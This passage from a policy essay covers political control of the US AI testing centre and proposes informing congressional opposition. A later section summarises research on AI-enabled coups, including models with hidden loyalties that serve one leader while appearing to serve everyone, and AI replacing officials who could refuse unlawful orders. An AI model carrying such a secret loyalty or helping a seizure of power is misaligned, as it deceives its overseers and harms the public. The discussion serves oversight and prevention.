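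The administration hired a director for the centre in April and forced him out within days. His successor left after three months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The November report that staff had been asked to answer informally to a White House office fits earlier coverage. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying The Information in October, said that three senior officials from the centre would report to Cairncross, who had stopped the testers' reports, and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Kratsios had said in July 2025 that the Biden administration had "hijacked" the parent institute and turned it into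 "a safety model evaluation agency", and that it should go back to setting standards (FedScoop's *Kratsios*).

One argument for the move is that a warning about a dangerous model should reach the White House quickly. Some people also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. But the centre can't publish, and its directors serve at the White House's discretion, so it could not easily resist an attempt to alter one.

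An informal reporting line is also harder for the opposition to examine than a formal one. If there were a written order, a committee could request it and see who may read a draft before it is final. Advice that reaches the president's staff is easier to withhold under executive privilege than a technical report in a Commerce Department file. Congress could require the centre to send each completed assessment to the relevant committees on the day it goes to the White House. Officials could still pressure the testers before an assessment was complete, but the committees would notice if officials rewrote it afterwards.

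### Spreading knowledge to prevent a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, offers a different reason to inform the opposition. It starts from the fact that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and that a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work, and would not refuse if someone had built it to obey one leader. The paper's particular concerns are models with secret loyalties, which serve one person while appearing to serve everyone, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems.

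One of their remedies is to share access to such systems, and information about them, among several independent groups, including other branches of government. The same argument supports sharing with other parties. In 2025 and 2026 Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so the administration could have informed congressional leaders without telling anyone outside its own party. Opposition politicians would be among the first to suffer from a seizure of power, so they have a strong motive to look for signs of one.

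Critics of wider access argue that it would slow urgent decisions and make secrets harder to keep. If an AI agent is hacking hospitals, officials may have only minutes to decide whether to shut it down, which is too little time to assemble eight members of Congress. More people would also know what the government's best systems can do, giving foreign intelligence services more targets.

Time pressure is a reason not to require the opposition's consent, but a much weaker reason not to tell it afterwards. Congress already accepts notice within 48 hours for military cyber operations. The security risk depends on what the briefing contains. To watch for an abuse of power, an opposition leader needs to know that a system exists, roughly what it can do, who commands it and who can overrule them. She doesn't need its weights or details of its current missions. Knowledge alone would address most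 of the concern about abuse, and letting her use the system would be much riskier.

A duty to notify Congress would give lawyers, commanders and company engineers a lawful reason to refuse orders or to report that no notice had gone out, even though a leader planning a coup would ignore it. An AI model secretly loyal to a leader is harder to deal with, because the officials giving the briefing might not know about the loyalty. Finding it would take technical experts who had access to the model and its training records and who answered to someone other than that leader. The whole argument is a forecast, since nobody has yet used AI to overthrow a government, and it is strongest for systems more capable and more widely used by the state than those of 2026.
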